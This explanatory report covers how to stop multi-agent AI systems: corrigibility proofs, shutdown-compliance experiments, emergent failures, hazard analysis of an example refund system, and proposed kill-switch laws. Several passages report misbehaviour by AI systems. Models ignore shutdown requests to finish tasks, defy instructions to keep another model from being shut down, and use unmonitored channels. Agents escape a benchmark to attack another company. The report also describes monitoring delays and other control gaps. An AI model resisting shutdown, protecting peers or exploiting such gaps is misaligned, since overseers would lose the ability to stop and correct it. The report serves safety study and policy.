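Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes rewarding an agent directly for waiting, instead of relying on its uncertainty. The agent receives separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

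An agent that puts deference first would wait in the advertising game whatever the other agent did, because no estimate of profits could outweigh the score for deferring. This suggests that the failure found by Agrawal and colleagues comes from the agents' reason for waiting. They wait because they are unsure, so they may stop waiting when another agent changes the odds.

Nayebi's result covers agents that create others, provided every new agent receives exactly the same scores and weights. It allows for some error in the agent's learned scores and in its planning. Over a task of many rounds, it sets an upper limit on the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. This limit is zero if there are no errors.

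The guarantee holds only if the safety margins between the weights outweigh everything that could follow in later rounds. Given how Nayebi defines those margins, the agent must be extremely short-sighted, counting each round for less than an eleventh as much as the round before. If it counts each round for a twelfth as much, the upper limit on the chance of failure grows roughly twelvefold with every round, and after five rounds it is about 22,600 times as high as after one. For long tasks, the guarantee is useful only if the errors are almost zero. Nayebi does not present the method as a ready-made solution for current language models.

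The inheritance condition would also not cover agents that join the work by another route, such as those recruited on the July 2026 message board. An attacker might also alter an agent's values. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### How AI models respond to a stop

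Biyani and colleagues tested how individual models respond to a shutdown request. Most complied, but the exceptions somewhat resemble the off-switch game. In the recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures to comply came after the agent had verified from the signature that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of all failures in those sessions, the agent's stated reason was that the task came first.

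The wording of the request also affected compliance. On all three sets of tasks, agents were most likely to comply when the message stated that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. In the game, this amounts to telling the agent that its work is worth nothing, whereas a warning about costs leaves it free to believe that finishing would be valuable. The game fits these results only loosely, because the tests did not detect the models calculating expected payoffs. Biyani and colleagues also caution that an agent's stated reason does not establish its motive.

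High compliance by each agent would not guarantee compliance by all, even if the agents had no influence on one another. The average failure rate in the developer sessions was 1.4%. If 50 agents each had that chance of ignoring a shutdown request, independently of the others, at least one would keep running about half the time. Incentives or imitation could link the agents' decisions and make this outcome more or less likely.

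There is some evidence that models depart from their instructions when following them would shut down another model. Fortune (2026) reports on a working paper by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, who gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI model being shut down. All seven defied their instructions in order to preserve the other model. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced.

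This behaviour differs from the failure in the advertising game, where the agents override the manager to get a better result for the firm and neither values the other's survival. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiment tests whether one model will help shut down another, so it does not show whether a model is less willing to be shut down itself. It is most relevant to systems in which staff send stop commands through an orchestrator and rely on it to shut down its subagents.

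A more direct test would be to send an agent the same shutdown request when it is alone, when another agent has just complied, and when another agent has just refused. Biyani and colleagues' method would suit this test well, since the recorded history could include messages from other agents. If the agent complied equally often in all three cases, that would support the premise that its willingness to stop does not depend on what other agents do.

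## Analysing what components do in combination

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a joint configuration that does not appear when people test its components one at a time. A joint configuration is a particular set of components together with their connections, permissions and stored state. Emergent behaviour follows from what the components do and how they are connected. Testing the two advertising agents separately, for example, could not have revealed that together they would override their manager.

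Engineers can look for such behaviour before it does damage by studying a description of the whole system, running the system in tests, or both.

### Traffic jams among AI drivers

Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, simulated 22 cars on a 230-metre ring road. The language model GLM-4-Flash drove each car. Every half second it received the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the recent history of both, and chose a change of speed. Its instructions were to drive steadily at about 30 km/h and never hit the car in front. Conventional software could override it to prevent a collision.

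When conventional software drove all 22 cars, traffic flowed at 7.8 metres per second, and the standard deviation of the cars' speeds was less than 0.001 metres per second. With the AI drivers, stop-and-go waves formed, the average speed fell to 5.4 metres per second, and the standard deviation rose to 2.1 metres per second.

The waves grew out of small differences in the speeds the drivers chose. All the drivers started with identical information, yet within half a second they had chosen nine different target speeds. These differences gradually closed some of the gaps between cars, in one case from 5.8 to 4.4 metres in about five seconds. The collision-avoidance software then braked hard, which forced the cars behind to brake too. Ten seconds into one run, three cars had almost the same speed and gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres. Two slowed slightly, while the third, which had the smallest gap,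 sped up. In their reasoning, all three drivers mentioned keeping a suitable gap.

Qi and Guan tried to produce the same waves with conventional drivers by adding random disturbances, delays and differences between the cars. The most effective of these raised the standard deviation to only 0.37 metres per second, so ordinary noise does not explain the result. They also rule out randomness in the model's word choice, because the waves hardly changed when they reduced it. That conclusion seems too strong, since they never eliminated this randomness and they trace the first disagreements to it.

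With two AI drivers among the 22, traffic flowed freely in all three runs, so a company that tried out two AI cars would have seen nothing wrong. With four, traffic jammed in three of ten runs, and with six it jammed in all ten. On a road with less than half as many cars per kilometre, no share of AI drivers caused the waves.

The study used one model and a simulated road where cars follow one another very closely. It also does not show that AI drivers are worse than people. Qi and Guan copied their set-up from a 2008 experiment in which 22 human drivers on a real ring road produced the same kind of jam.

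### Separate agents with one budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of serving several people who share a resource, either with one coordinator agent for everybody or with a separate agent for each person. In one of four settings, between four and sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

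Larger teams did worse partly because most of their agents never acted. As teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%, so the number of active agents rose only from about three to four. The pattern resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found.

An agent could be sent a stop command and still not have it in view when it acts. Something similar happened in another setting, where agents arranged a group order or booking and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order, someone sent this request to the agent that placed the order. But the agent had the message in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of those runs, depending on the model.

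The researchers reran the failed cases but blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these runs honoured the request, compared with 46% of unchanged reruns. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order made almost no difference, at 47%.

Teams can outperform a single coordinator. In a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent patients, adding three instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. Comparing teams with a coordinator also changes two things at once, because the coordinator acts alone and sees every user's request.

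Removing an interaction and running the system again shows more precisely whether the interaction causes a problem. According to *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, if the problem remains unchanged, it comes from a single agent. If it becomes rarer or milder, the interaction was amplifying it, and if it disappears, the interaction created it. The test does not work for problems such as collusion, which have no meaning without the interaction.

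Paliskara and colleagues ran a version of this test by cutting off messages between agents. Without messages, the Opus 5 teams' score fell from 30% to 7% in the budget setting but rose from 70% to 81% in the clinic, where agents could still read shared patient notes. The same kind of connection can therefore help one system and harm another, and engineers cannot tell which it will do from the connection alone.

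### A hazard analysis of the refund system

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous interactions by examining who controls what. It is based on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) illustrates the need for STPA with a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in the Netherlands. While operators were restarting a reactor, an automatic device closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the system that burns off waste gas. This also trapped gas in the reactor, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst. The safety devices worked as designed, so checking each one for faults would have found nothing.

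Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps, which a small analysis of the shop's refund system can illustrate. The analyst begins by listing losses, which are outcomes that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. The shop has two:

- Loss 1: the shop loses money.
- Loss 2: honest customers do not get the refunds they are owed.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough:

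- Hazard 1: a refund is on its way for a claim that staff have flagged as fraudulent (loss 1).
- Hazard 2: the system holds more than one live order for the same refund (loss 1).
- Hazard 3: an honest refund is stuck (loss 2).

A hazard does not always lead to a loss. If the payment company agrees to recall a fraudulent refund, the shop loses nothing. But the shop cannot count on a recall, so the analysis concentrates on states the shop can prevent. The handbook also advises against naming causes at this stage. "The payments agent malfunctions" would be a poor hazard because it would draw attention away from the ways a fraudulent refund can go out while the agent works perfectly. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, such as "no refund may be on its way for a flagged claim".

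In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of which parts command which others and what information comes back. Staff, at the top, command the orchestrator, which commands the research agent and the payments agent. Staff also set the nightly job's timetable and hold the payment key. They can make requests of the payment company but cannot give it orders. The diagram shows where feedback is missing. Staff get no routine report of what is in the queue, and the nightly job checks only for the word "approved", so it does not detect when staff have flagged a claim. The analyst also notes each controller's picture of the system's state. For example, an employee who sees that the payments agent has stopped may believe that refunds have stopped.

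The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the table applies them to the shop's attempts to stop refunds.

| What goes wrong | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | Staff flag a claim but leave its order in the queue | 1 |
| The command itself does harm | An employee cancels the payment key over one doubtful claim while 40 honest refunds are waiting | 3 |
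| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | An employee stops the payments agent at 15:05, a minute after it queued the order | 1 |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | Staff issue a new payment key before they remove duplicate orders from the queue | 2 |

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about. Suppose a fraud alert goes out at 15:02, two minutes before the payments agent writes the order, and the refund is paid anyway. The analyst looks for causes in four places:

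1. The decision: the employee sees the alert at once but has to wait for a manager's permission.
2. The feedback: the alert sits in an inbox until 15:30.
3. The path of the command: the employee stops the orchestrator in time, but the software does not pass the command on. The payments agent finds the approved case in shared memory and writes the order.
4. The response: the employee stops all three agents at 15:05, but the queue delivers the order at 15:10.

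In the third scenario, every agent would obey the stop command, but the command reaches only one of them. Each scenario calls for a different remedy. Training staff to react faster would help only with the first, and would achieve nothing if the software stopped the wrong components. In the fourth, the shop must also notice the fraud, decide what to do and pause the queue within the six minutes an order spends there.

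STPA can examine only the connections drawn on the diagram. An analyst at OpenAI who drew the package store only as a supplier of software would have had no reason to consider that agents might leave notes there. The method does not estimate how likely a scenario is, and two analysts may draw different diagrams of the same system.

The assumption that commands flow downwards is also less reliable with AI. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after one of Leveson's books, points out that a capable agent can act on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it. For example, if the shop's orchestrator writes the daily summary that staff read, it influences the people who decide whether to stop it.

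### Coding agents inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They presented the study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. No company publishes full details of its controls, so they put together a generic set from relevant laws and the safety policies and reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

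System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) starts from a written plan for running a system. The analyst checks whether every duty has an owner who receives the necessary feedback, and whether the owners coordinate. In the published plans, Carlucci and colleagues found no named person or team responsible for four duties, including pausing or restricting a model. The plans name an officer who can authorise wider use of a model before its audit is complete, but nobody who can reduce its use. They describe access controls in some detail, but not who keeps the underlying rules up to date. The companies may well have assigned these duties privately. STECA can show that a plan has gaps, but people may not follow even a complete plan.

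The STPA part of the study produced about 250 scenarios, which the researchers condensed to about 30. In one, safety staff shut down an agent only after it has produced harmful output, because the decision took too long or the warning arrived late. In another, the agent keeps writing code after an engineer has told it to stop, perhaps because its training favours finishing the task.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from everyday work. The analyst lists the activities involved, what each one needs and produces, and how much it normally varies, and then looks for ordinary variations that could combine into something dangerous. Carlucci and colleagues describe four such patterns:

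- Several safeguards weaken together. Staff under pressure to be productive add exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that rarely find anything, and review more code in the same time.
- The company upgrades its model overnight, but its monitoring is still adjusted to the old one.
- The agent's own code and tests become the standard by which people and programs judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently.

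In the first pattern, small declines in individual checks multiply. If three independent checks each go from missing 5% of bad changes to missing 10%, eight times as many bad changes get past all three. A manager who looked at any one check would see only a modest decline.

FRAM also drew attention to timing. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI's monitoring reviewed its coding agents' sessions after a delay of about 30 minutes. A warning might therefore arrive after a reviewer had accepted the code. In the shop, a monitor with that delay would report a bad refund order 24 minutes after the queue had delivered it.

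FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, but these researchers had only documents. The method also assumes that technology behaves much the same each time and that nobody is deliberately evading the controls. The researchers had to drop the first assumption for AI agents, and the second would be false if an agent were trying to avoid detection.

### Promises that depend on assumptions

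Engineers can avoid examining the whole system at once if they can prove something about each part and then combine the proofs. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component comes with a promise that it keeps as long as its surroundings satisfy a stated assumption. Let ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ mean that component M guarantees G whenever its surroundings satisfy A. The basic rule is

if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨B⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee G whenever B holds

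In the shop, M₁ is the nightly job. It guarantees that it never creates a second order for the same refund (G), assuming that any refund still unconfirmed at 02:00 has no order left in the queue (A). M₂ is the queue. It satisfies A as long as the payment key works (B), because it then delivers every order by 02:00. The shop may run for years without a duplicate order even if nobody has written down B.

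Cancelling the payment key makes assumption B false, which is why the nightly job duplicated the orders left in the queue after the emergency at 14:00. Both components behaved as their programmers promised, but the emergency stop had broken the assumption that made them safe together. Engineers therefore need to check such assumptions for each intervention they might use, as well as for normal operation.

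Forgotten assumptions also played a part in the explosion at the Shell plant. According to Leveson, tests had once shown that the material in the reactor would not react with the liquid used to heat it. The material's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the tests. Leveson recommends recording such assumptions during the hazard analysis and watching for signs that they no longer hold.

Two components can also depend on each other's guarantees. This works for prohibitions if engineers can show that each component obeys the rule at the next step provided the other has obeyed it so far. It fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. For example, the shop's finance and customer-service programs are each designed to act once the other has acted, so neither ever acts.

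Assumptions are hard to state when the components are language-model agents. A programmer can require that an order contain a claim number and an amount below £100. It is much harder to specify which notes in a case file will never mislead a payments agent, since the agent may respond to wording nobody anticipated. The agent's own promise is also uncertain. Qi and Guan found that in 18% of the half-second intervals in one run, at least two cars in similar conditions chose opposite changes of speed. A model upgrade may change the promise. An agent that discovers a new tool or message channel also changes the surroundings on which other promises depend.

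One response is to replace absolute guarantees with probabilistic ones. Suppose each of 20 components meets its guarantee in 99% of jobs. All 20 will then meet their guarantees in at least 80% of jobs, and in about 82% if failures are independent. But the 99% comes from tests, so it applies only if the components receive inputs in the full system similar to those in the tests.

Guarantees usually belong in ordinary software around the agents. For example, the queue could reject a second order for the same claim no matter what an agent writes. Qi and Guan also recommend enforcing stability outside the language model. The choice of guarantee matters, though, because in their experiment software designed to prevent collisions helped turn small disagreements into traffic jams.

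### A million configurations

If each of 20 components can be on or off, the system has

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

configurations. Testing each of them for one minute would take two years. In combinatorial testing, testers instead choose a small set of configurations that covers every possible setting of every pair of components. There are 190 pairs, and each has four settings, which makes 760 cases. But a single test covers one setting of all 190 pairs at once, so eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover every case. There are 9,120 cases for triples, which 18 tests can cover.

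This is very efficient if faults involve only two or three components. If a fault appears only when five particular components are in one combination of states, one in 32 random configurations will reveal it, and 18 random tests have about a 44% chance of including one. For a fault that needs ten components, the chance is below 2%. The traffic study suggests that some faults need more than two components, because no run with two AI drivers produced a jam.

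Describing only whether each component is on or off also leaves out the order of events. Staff could stop 20 components in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and the order matters if, for instance, stopping an agent sets off a backup task.

AI agents add another difficulty because the same test can give different results each time. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, testers need 59 runs of a configuration for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating all 18 tests 59 times takes 1,062 runs. Paliskara and colleagues report that a team of Opus 5 agents used 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) to run 74 scenarios once, or about 46 million per scenario. At that rate, the 1,062 runs would use about 49 billion tokens.

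Hazard analysis can make better use of such a budget by suggesting which large combinations to test. The shop's duplicate refunds require a cancelled key, a full queue, an active nightly job and a new key, in that order. Tests that cover every pair would probably miss this sequence, but an analyst who has worked through the fourth row of the table can write one test for it.

### Simulation and staged deployment

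A simulation runs real agents, or simplified versions of them, in an artificial environment. Engineers can repeat an experiment many times, change one thing at a time and let dangerous events run their course. Qi and Guan, for example, let dozens of simulated fleets jam, which they could hardly have done with real ones.

A simulation contains only what its builders thought to include. If the shop tests its refund system against a simulated payment company that confirms every order immediately, the nightly job will never find an unconfirmed order, so the test won't show that the job can create duplicates. A simulation also has to be sealed off from the outside world, because agents in a test can attack real systems, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did.

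Reid and colleagues therefore recommend staged testing, in which a company starts with simulations and gradually exposes the system to real consequences. They advise companies to combine simulations with records of real use, comparisons with a baseline, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, because no single method is reliable enough. The shop might first let the agents propose refunds while staff make the payments, then let them handle one claim in a hundred, and then one in ten.

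A successful stage is limited evidence of reliability. If 300 refunds go through without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean three mistakes a day at 300 refunds a day.

Systems with a tipping point are harder to deal with. In the traffic study, a single trial with four AI drivers had about a 70% chance of going smoothly, but adding two more drivers caused a jam every time. Companies can reduce this risk by adding agents in small steps and repeating each stage several times. They also need to watch for early signs of trouble, such as shrinking gaps between cars or a growing queue of refunds, and to practise stopping the system before they add more agents.

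Gradual drift, as in the first FRAM pattern, may take months to appear, and the staged tests are usually over by then. Repeating some of these tests after each model upgrade and at regular intervals would help detect it.

### How well the methods work

Experiments that run whole systems provide the best evidence of hazards that tests of single models miss. Qi and Guan measured traffic jams, and Paliskara and colleagues measured lost value and missed requests, both using agents that could handle their individual tasks. These experiments show that combinations can fail, but the failure rates apply to the simulated settings. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works on testing and benchmarks for multi-agent systems, and they list isolating the effect of interaction as one of the field's unsolved problems.

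The evidence for hazard analysis is less direct. Carlucci and colleagues argue that testing the model alone would not have revealed any of their findings. This is plausible, since such tests would not show that nobody at the company has been assigned the power to pause a model. But they have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice. Because they used AI models to suggest scenarios, they treat the items on their lists as candidates and accept that the lists may be incomplete.

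There is little research on how STPA performs with many agents. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI with a set of prompts that help analysts look for causes. It covers a simple arrangement and leaves systems with several AI agents, or with no single controller, to later work.

Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist, even in conventional industries. The most informative one, in her view, concerned part of a fertiliser plant where a fire had occurred. Two teams analysed it without knowing about the fire. The first, a team of experts, used HAZOP, an older method that examines what happens if flow, pressure or another condition departs from plan. That team recommended 436 actions but missed the one that would have prevented the fire. The second team used STPA and found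 the problem with less than half the people and time. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and Leveson has an obvious interest in the result.

The July incident at OpenAI is a rough check on the study by Carlucci and colleagues, which appeared about a month earlier. They had warned that a company might shut down an agent too late, and OpenAI began to stop its agents 22 days after the first clear alert. Late shutdown is a very general hazard, so the match is weak evidence for the method. Their background material quotes Anthropic's warning that models will find channels nobody is monitoring. But their STPA diagram contained only one AI agent, so they could not have used it to find a message board on which hundreds of agents shared their work.

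## Who can stop a shared system, and at what cost

Analysis may show engineers exactly which component to stop, but someone still needs the right to stop it and has to accept the consequences. Two of the seven premises for stopping a whole system are that the person in charge has authority over every component and can bear the consequences of stopping. Both are harder to satisfy when several companies run the components. Lawmakers have begun to propose compulsory off switches, mostly for the companies that provide AI models, but the model provider's switch is one of the least useful in the shop's refund system.

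### Power, authority and readiness

To stop a component, a person or company needs technical power, legal authority and practical readiness. Technical power is a switch that works. Legal authority is the right to use it, which may come from ownership, a contract or the law. Readiness means somebody will notice the problem, decide and act in time.

Organisations often lack at least one of the three things they need to stop a system: technical power, authority and a procedure. The payment company has the technical power to hold the shop's £60 refund until Wednesday, but its contract may not allow it to hold a valid order because of its own suspicions. A government may have the authority to order a shutdown but no access to the machines. In 2012, Knight Capital had the power and authority to stop its order router, but no procedure for doing so.

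*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), published in November by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a kill switch. This may not be the technology's developer or owner. Officials who want to order a shutdown have to find out where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them. They also need a way to check that the shutdown worked. If they start working this out during an emergency, they will probably respond late.

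OpenAI has been trying to improve its readiness since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, reports that the company told 31 members of Congress on 2 September that its researchers and security engineers have 30 minutes to verify whether an alert is genuine. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Thirty minutes is much shorter than the 22 days that passed between the first clear alert and the shutdown in July, but it would still be too slow for the shop's six-minute queue.

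### Four companies and one refund

If the shop rents its AI model from one company and its computers from another, four companies can switch off some part of the refund system.

| Company | What it can switch off | What it can see | Who else is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The shop's account, or the model for every customer | The text that the shop's agents exchange with the model, but not the queue | Every other customer, if it withdraws the model |
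| Cloud host | The computers that run the agents, the queue and the nightly job | Computing use and network traffic, but usually not what an order is for | Users of anything else on those computers, such as the shop's website |
| The shop | Its agents, queue, nightly job and payment key | Everything up to delivery, and then only what the payment company reports | Honest customers waiting for refunds |
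| Payment company | The shop's access or its whole service, and perhaps a single refund | Every order it has accepted, but not the complaint behind it | Other shops, if it suspends the whole service |

At 15:05 the model provider could disable every agent in the shop, and the refund would still go out, because the queue contains no AI. The cloud host could stop the queue, but doing so would take down other services, and the host does not know that the claim is fraudulent. The shop does know, and it can remove that one order from the queue until 15:10. After that, only the payment company can stop the refund, and it has to rely on the shop's report that something is wrong.

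A contract could close some of this gap, for example by requiring the payment company to cancel any refund at the shop's request any time before the money moves on Wednesday. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that some companies are already adding provisions like a kill switch to their contracts with AI vendors.

Divided authority can make stopping either easier or harder, depending on how the companies are connected. Suppose three companies each have a 90% chance of acting in time, independently of one another. If every refund has to pass through all three, any one of them can block it, and the chance that at least one does is

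1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%

If refunds can take three separate routes, each under a different company, all three have to act, and the chance falls to

0.9³ ≈ 73%

A drawback of the first arrangement is that if each company wrongly blocks refunds on one day in a hundred, honest customers lose the service on about three.

### How dependence raises the price of stopping

Officials at Britain's Foreign Office once asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* answers with six properties that make a system hard to unplug:

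- It becomes powerful too quickly for people to react.
- People fail to notice its power or its harmful aims.
- It has no single point of failure.
- Other valuable things depend on it.
- It can defend itself, for example with weapons, propaganda or legal protection.
- It copies itself or expands.

A system with enough of any one of these can be very hard to unplug. Sourbut expected dependence to cause the most immediate difficulty. Unplugging the system damages other things, which makes unplugging it less attractive. It also gives the people who value those things a reason to resist, so it becomes unclear who the "we" in the officials' question is. Some of that resistance may come from emotional attachment to an AI companion, or from concern for the AI's welfare, which Sourbut thinks is probably misplaced.

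A simple calculation shows what the first effect does to a decision. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, H the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, and C the cost of stopping, which people pay whether the alarm is genuine or not. Stopping is worthwhile if

p > C/H

Suppose the shop gets a fraud alert about a batch of refunds worth £3,600. If its staff can still issue refunds by hand, stopping the automated system for a day might cost £360 in overtime, so they should stop it if the alert has more than a 10% chance of being right. If nobody remembers how to issue refunds by hand, complaints and disputes might raise the cost to £2,700, and the staff would need to be 75% sure. The queued orders will go through while they investigate. Dependence on the system therefore makes stopping it slower and more expensive, even though the switch itself hasn't changed.

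The calculation is different again for a company with many customers. If the payment company could stop the batch only by suspending its service to 5,000 shops, which would cost each shop £360, it would cause £1.8 million of damage to prevent a £3,600 fraud, so it should refuse to suspend the service even if it were certain of the fraud.

Sourbut recommends avoiding dependence on unproven systems, or planning in advance how to reduce the damage from a shutdown. For the shop, this could mean having staff issue a few refunds by hand each week, so that they remember how.

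### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale. The order therefore amounted to a global shutdown. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

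The episode shows that a provider can withdraw a model from all its customers on a government's order. The government had the authority to exclude one group of users, and the company could exclude any account, but a selective stop became a general one because the company could not tell which accounts belonged to the group.

Customers lost access whether or not they had anything to do with the government's concern. DevX's *AI Safety Shouldn’t Mean Hitting the Kill Switch* reports that they included cybersecurity teams that said the models helped them keep networks safe. The article is an opinion piece against blunt shutdowns, and it is better evidence of who lost access than of how much damage followed. The withdrawal was a fairly mild test of dependence, because it affected only two models and customers could presumably switch to others. Losing every model from a major provider at once would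 be a harder test.

To illustrate what a customer might face, suppose the shop's refund system handles 300 refunds a day, its agents all run on Fable 5, and staff can process only 60 a day by hand. The agents stop on 12 June, while the queue and the nightly job keep processing the refunds already approved. The backlog grows by 240 a day and reaches 4,560 by 1 July.

The shop could avoid this by having its agents switch automatically to another provider's model. Stopping Fable 5 would then disrupt the shop very little, but it would not stop the refunds, because another model would take over. Backup models reduce dependence, the fourth property on Sourbut's list, by removing the single point of failure, the third. This helps with control if the model itself is dangerous, because the shop can give that model up more easily, but if the danger lies in the instructions, the shared memory or the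 permissions, the replacement will probably repeat the harm.

### What the US Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, as H.R. 9917. It was still a proposal when CSET published its analysis on 12 November.

The 13 July draft of the AI Kill Switch Act covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It binds companies that offer such a system through an API or hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* gives the same thresholds for the bill as introduced. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold, which should reassure businesses that only use AI.

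Under the draft, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to make rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup.

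DHS could order a company to act once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds require no damage, such as sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding an action from a monitor. The response would have to be proportionate. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, notify users where it could, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if DHS did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

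Two details weaken the draft as a guarantee that companies will be ready to shut a system down. It does not itself require them to rehearse a shutdown, and a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that found its switch was broken could therefore have a month to repair it without penalty.

The draft also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began with a benchmark run, so OpenAI could have argued that the draft did not cover it. DHS could have replied that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked another company. The sponsors had this text six days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so they cannot have written the exclusion with that case in mind.

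### Other bills, an executive order and a European law

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September by asking for the Senate's unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objected, which blocked that request but did not defeat the bill.

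According to Josh Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents, while other organisations would receive guidance. Gottheimer's office says he and Representative Mike Lawler introduced the bill on 9 September, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among bills that had not been formally introduced.

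California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that places no immediate duty on AI companies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. They were to consider a kill switch for the most advanced models. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) adds that an independent organisation would keep verifying that the switch works, which would go further than the federal draft. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

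Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to design them so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

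None of these measures covers a network of components that belong to different companies. The last column of the table shows the hypothetical case in which each measure applies where the shop and its suppliers operate.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | What it covers | Help with the £60 refund at 15:05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest AI providers | One company's model, for some users or all | None, because the order is already in the queue |
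| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of advanced models | One model | None, for the same reason |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors | All the AI agents on one organisation's systems | Little, because the queue and the nightly job are not agents |
| California's order | State officials | One model, if the state adopts the idea | None |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | One system, wherever a customer deploys it | Probably none, because ordinary refunds are not a high-risk use |

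The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to covering a network, but an organisation can revoke access only within its own systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act could cover several agents if one provider sold them as a single system, but it would not give a shop the right to stop a payment company's agent.

### The case for compulsory switches and the case against

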